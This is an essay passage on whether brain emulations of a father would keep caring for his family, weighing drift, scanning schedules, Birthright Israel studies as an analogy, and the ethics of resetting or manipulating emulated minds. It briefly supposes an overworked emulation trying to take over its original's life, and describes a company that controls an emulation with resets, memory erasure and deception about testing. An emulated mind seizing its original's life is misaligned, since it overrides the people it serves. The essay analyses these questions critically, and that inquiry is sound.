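If a scan could leave the brain unharmed, the father would still be alive, and the emulation could use him as a guide. A 2025 proposal for making AI safe by emulating people distinguishes two claims. "Weak upload sufficiency" is the claim that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. "Strong upload sufficiency" is the claim that an emulation could want almost exactly what its original wanted before the scan, and even act as the original's agent. Its author is confident of the weak claim but thinks the strong one holds for only some people. He also expects an emulation made from a single scan to drift away from its original unless it keeps studying that person.

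His confidence in the weak claim rests largely on introspection. He feels protective of the man he was ten or fifteen years ago, and he expects that as an emulation he would feel the same about his original. But a past self makes no demands on him, while a living original has the house and the marriage and may also be giving the orders. He acknowledges that an emulation forced to work constantly without reward might try to take over its original's life.

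An emulation of a father could keep track of how he changes by talking to him and studying recordings of his brain activity, but this might tell it what he wants without making it want the same. Alternatively, an operator could scan him again and start a new emulation, which would remember recent events such as Sunday lunch. It would lack whatever the old emulation had lived through since the previous scan. With weekly scans and an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, that would be nineteen years of experience. One reader of the proposal objected that a person's values change over ten years even at normal speed, so a faster copy would diverge sooner.

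Synchronising also copies whatever the original feels. If he falls out with his daughter, so does his emulation. Other readers worried that an emulation sharing the aims of a cruel or fanatical original would be a disaster. The proposed answer was to emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could restrain the others, as people do now.

The weak claim, if true, could still matter a great deal. An emulation that cared only slightly about its original would want him to have air, food and a functioning city, and a powerful emulation could provide them. But his daughter would still have her biological father and might not want a second one. The emulation's tie to living people could then depend on the original alone and end when he died.

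### Slow lives and scanned households

Copies could stay in contact with relatives by running slowly. If one copy did this for the whole clan, the fast copies would have no memory of the visits, so the copies could take turns. Suppose ten copies each spend one week in ten with the family at human speed. If they spent the other nine weeks running at ten times human speed, each would see the daughter about every two subjective years, but at a thousand times human speed the wait would be about 170 years. The rota would also reduce the clan's output by a tenth. Competitors might win every contract with an advantage of 0.6%, so only a clan with some protected income could afford it.

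Scanning whole households together would end the separation but leave the emulations with fewer people to care about outside, as happens when migrants' families join them abroad. Staggered scanning would do more for the humans who remained. Each newcomer would arrive with fresh memories of the biological world and with relatives still in it, much as a newly arrived spouse seems to renew a migrant family's ties to the old country. If one person arrived each calendar week, a clan running at a thousand times human speed would receive a newcomer every nineteen subjective years, or about once a generation. But if the newcomers all came from the founder's circle of fifty relatives and friends, everyone in it would be scanned within a calendar year.

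### Ten days in Israel

Human communities worried about fading ties usually try to arrange more contact. The most thoroughly studied attempt is Birthright Israel, which since 1999 has taken young adult Jews, mostly from the United States, on free ten-day group trips to Israel. Its participants are more like emulations raised without biological relatives than like the emulated father, because most of them grew up outside the country the trip is meant to attach them to.

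Researchers at Brandeis University have usually compared people who went on Birthright Israel trips with people who applied but did not go, often because places ran out or the dates did not suit them. This is much better than comparing travellers with everybody else, since applying already shows some interest. In *Generation Birthright Israel*, the first long-term study, Saxe, Phillips and colleagues (2009) randomly sampled 2,266 applicants from the winters of 2001 to 2004 and interviewed 1,223 of them. They reported that attachment to Israel deepened among those who had travelled.

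The group later followed applicants from 2001 to 2009 to see whether the effect lasted as they grew older. In *Jewish Futures Project. Birthright Israel's First Decade of Applicants*, Wright, Hecht and Saxe (2020) found that, among applicants in committed relationships, those who had gone on the trip were 21 percentage points more likely to feel somewhat or very connected to Israel than similar applicants who had not. In *Jewish Futures Project. L'Dor v'Dor*, Volodarsky, Wright and colleagues (2025) report on a survey conducted between May 2023 and January 2024 and describe the effects as stable.

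Pew's 2020 survey of American Jews provides a check that does not depend on who applied to Birthright. The Brandeis researchers used it to compare Birthright travellers aged 18 to 46 with people of similar background who had never been to Israel, leaving out anyone raised Orthodox. The travellers were 27 percentage points more likely to feel attached to Israel and 22 points more likely to have a Jewish spouse. They were also somewhat more likely to give to Jewish charities, but not significantly more likely to keep kosher or attend services.

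The most recent results come from the summer of 2025, when war between Israel and Iran forced Birthright to evacuate its participants by sea. *A Summer of Uncertainty* (Wright, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of participants who felt "very much" connected to Israel rose from 53% before the trip to 74% three or four months after it. Applicants who stayed at home showed no observable change overall, but among the liberals in that group, the share reporting a connection fell from 31% to 23%, according to eJewishPhilanthropy. Part of the trip's value for some people may therefore have been to prevent a decline.

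There are several reasons to treat these figures as upper estimates. Birthright paid for the 2025 study. Saxe, Charles Kadushin and Theodore Sasson, who argued in the dispute described earlier that such trips were strengthening young Jews' ties to Israel, also helped evaluate the trips. Some of the 2025 applicants who stayed at home had decided against going, and people who withdraw from a trip to a war zone may differ from those who go in ways that no questionnaire records. Response rates were 21% before the trip and 11% after it, though the researchers weighted the answers to compensate.

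The participants have also changed. The share who already felt very connected to Israel before the trip rose from 29% in 2023 to 53% in 2025, and the share who called themselves conservative rose from 20% to 42%. The 2025 result therefore shows that a trip can strengthen attachment in people who mostly felt connected already. The older cohorts are better evidence about people who felt less connected.

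In the long-running panel, 59% of those who had travelled answered the latest survey, compared with 31% of those who had not. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the travellers who answered and 40% of the others who answered felt attached, a gap of 20 points. If people who didn't answer were half as likely to feel attached in both groups, the true gap would still be about 20 points. If that were true only of the travellers, the gap would shrink to about 8 points. The second case seems less plausible, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

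The trips are not a close match for family love, even on a generous reading, because they strengthen attachment to a country and a people, and participants spend them mainly with others of their own age. They might show how an emulation raised among emulations could come to identify with biological humans, but they are weak evidence about whether a father would go on loving his daughter. Earlier research found that participants' parents became more interested in Israel, especially if they had never been there. A raised emulation that returned from a visit with stories might similarly revive an older emulation's interest.

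Fast emulations would find it hard to fit in repeat visits. The longest follow-ups cover about two decades, which an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience in a week. If it repeated a ten-day visit after every two decades of its own time, it would spend ten days away for every seven at work. At ten times human speed, it would need to go only once every two calendar years, which an ordinary holiday allowance would cover. The effect might well last much longer than two decades, but nobody has followed the travellers long enough to know.

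### Rewinding a person

Organised visits leave people free to lose interest, whereas resetting a mind takes something away from it. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that applying frequent resets or some of its tests to human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, examine these problems through an imagined emulation called Emma. A company builds her from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then trains her until she is safe and useful. It deletes copies that behave badly, erases memories, changes beliefs it dislikes and deceives her about whether she is still in a test. It keeps resetting her to an earlier state because she works best when fresh, and it finds that she does office tasks best when she believes she has just had a nap after a pleasant holiday. Bradley and Saad count ten ways the company plausibly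 wrongs her, including wrongful destruction, brainwashing and stunting (deliberately limiting her abilities). They conclude that people should delay creating such minds until they can resolve these issues, but they do not claim that ethical treatment is impossible.

Shulman compares deleting a copy to forgetting a party, which is easiest to accept when the copy has lived for only an hour. A father reset after twenty years would lose the friendships he had made and whatever he had come to understand in that time. His friends would lose him too, since the man who came back would not know them, and they would grieve whichever theory of personal identity is right.

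Bradley and Saad doubt that saving the later man before restoring the earlier one solves the problem. Backups reduce wrongful destruction by creating more minds that somebody must look after, and nothing guarantees that those backups will survive. It might be better to let each displaced father retire at human speed, where he could talk to his daughter. Running him would cost only a thousandth as much as running a worker at a thousand times human speed. If the worker were reset every five subjective years, though, 200 retirees would accumulate each calendar year. They would add a fifth to the cost of running the worker after one calendar year and double it after five.

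Another possibility is to compensate the emulation with a pleasant life. Bradley and Saad object that kindness at other times does not cancel a wrong, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle anyone to punch her. Benefits in one life also cannot compensate for harm in another, so giving the surviving copy a happy life cannot make up for deleting the others.

Designing the emulation to welcome its treatment raises harder questions. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers give it a passionate desire to dive into the Sun and report what it finds. If it sincerely wants to go, its makers may not be wronging it. Bradley and Saad reply that Emma's makers cannot give her such wishes from the start and would have to manipulate her into having them. They add that a mind should have the chance to reflect on its values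 and revise them, so Emma's endorsement would justify her treatment only as long as she continued to give it freely. Emma also cannot consent in advance to the process that makes her agreeable, because her trainers withhold the facts she would need.

These objections apply less strongly to an emulated father. He existed before anyone scanned him, he could read the terms, and his love for his daughter is his own. Choosing to be reminded of her with photographs, calls or a yearly visit is no more sinister than celebrating a wedding anniversary. But if an operator made him unable to wonder whether he still cared, that would be much closer to what Emma's makers do when they make her averse to examining her own values.

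A father who agreed on the day of his scan to be reset every twenty years might be horrified by the prospect in year nineteen. Parfit's nobleman bound his later self to give up only land, whereas the emulation would lose part of its life. A fair agreement would probably let him refuse the reset and retire. The fathers who had changed most would then be the most likely to refuse.

### Change that the mind itself endorses

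All these methods assume that drift is a fault. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that the same techniques would also block changes that come from reflection and learning about the world, and expresses the hope that many institutions would want to allow such changes. The paper's extreme case is an institution that halts philosophy because it is afraid of changing its mind.

Some people argue that a change in an emulation's attachments doesn't need correcting if the emulation approves of what it has become. Most adults are glad their priorities have changed since they were sixteen. An emulation might love its daughter less exclusively after five centuries because it had come to care about other people's children too, and it would be odd to treat that as damage.

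But the later self always conducts the review, using the later values, so a father who had forgotten how to care would also report that he was content. In the discussion of the 2025 proposal, one sceptic guessed that about 70% of people's approval of their own changes was circular in this way and another 20% was after-the-fact justification, leaving only 10% that the earlier self would have accepted. These numbers are a personal impression, but the distinction is useful, and a saved copy could be used to test it. The operator could wake a copy of the father saved in the week of the scan, describe his later self to him accurately, and see whether he recognised growth or felt betrayed.

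The earlier self's judgment should not automatically win, because he may have a narrower outlook. When he and the later self disagree, their reasons matter. If the later self says "I have other people to love as well", the younger father might come to accept that. If he says "I haven't thought about her for three hundred years", he has lost something and may not notice it.

The daughter also has a stake in the answer, and neither version of her father can decide it for her. A parent who stops loving a young child still has to support the child, even if he sincerely endorses the change. On the day of the scan, an emulation could put money in trust for his daughter, or sign a promise to protect her that his later self could not cancel. A court could enforce such commitments without examining his feelings or restoring his mind to an earlier state, as long as the emulations who came to run the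 courts still respected them.
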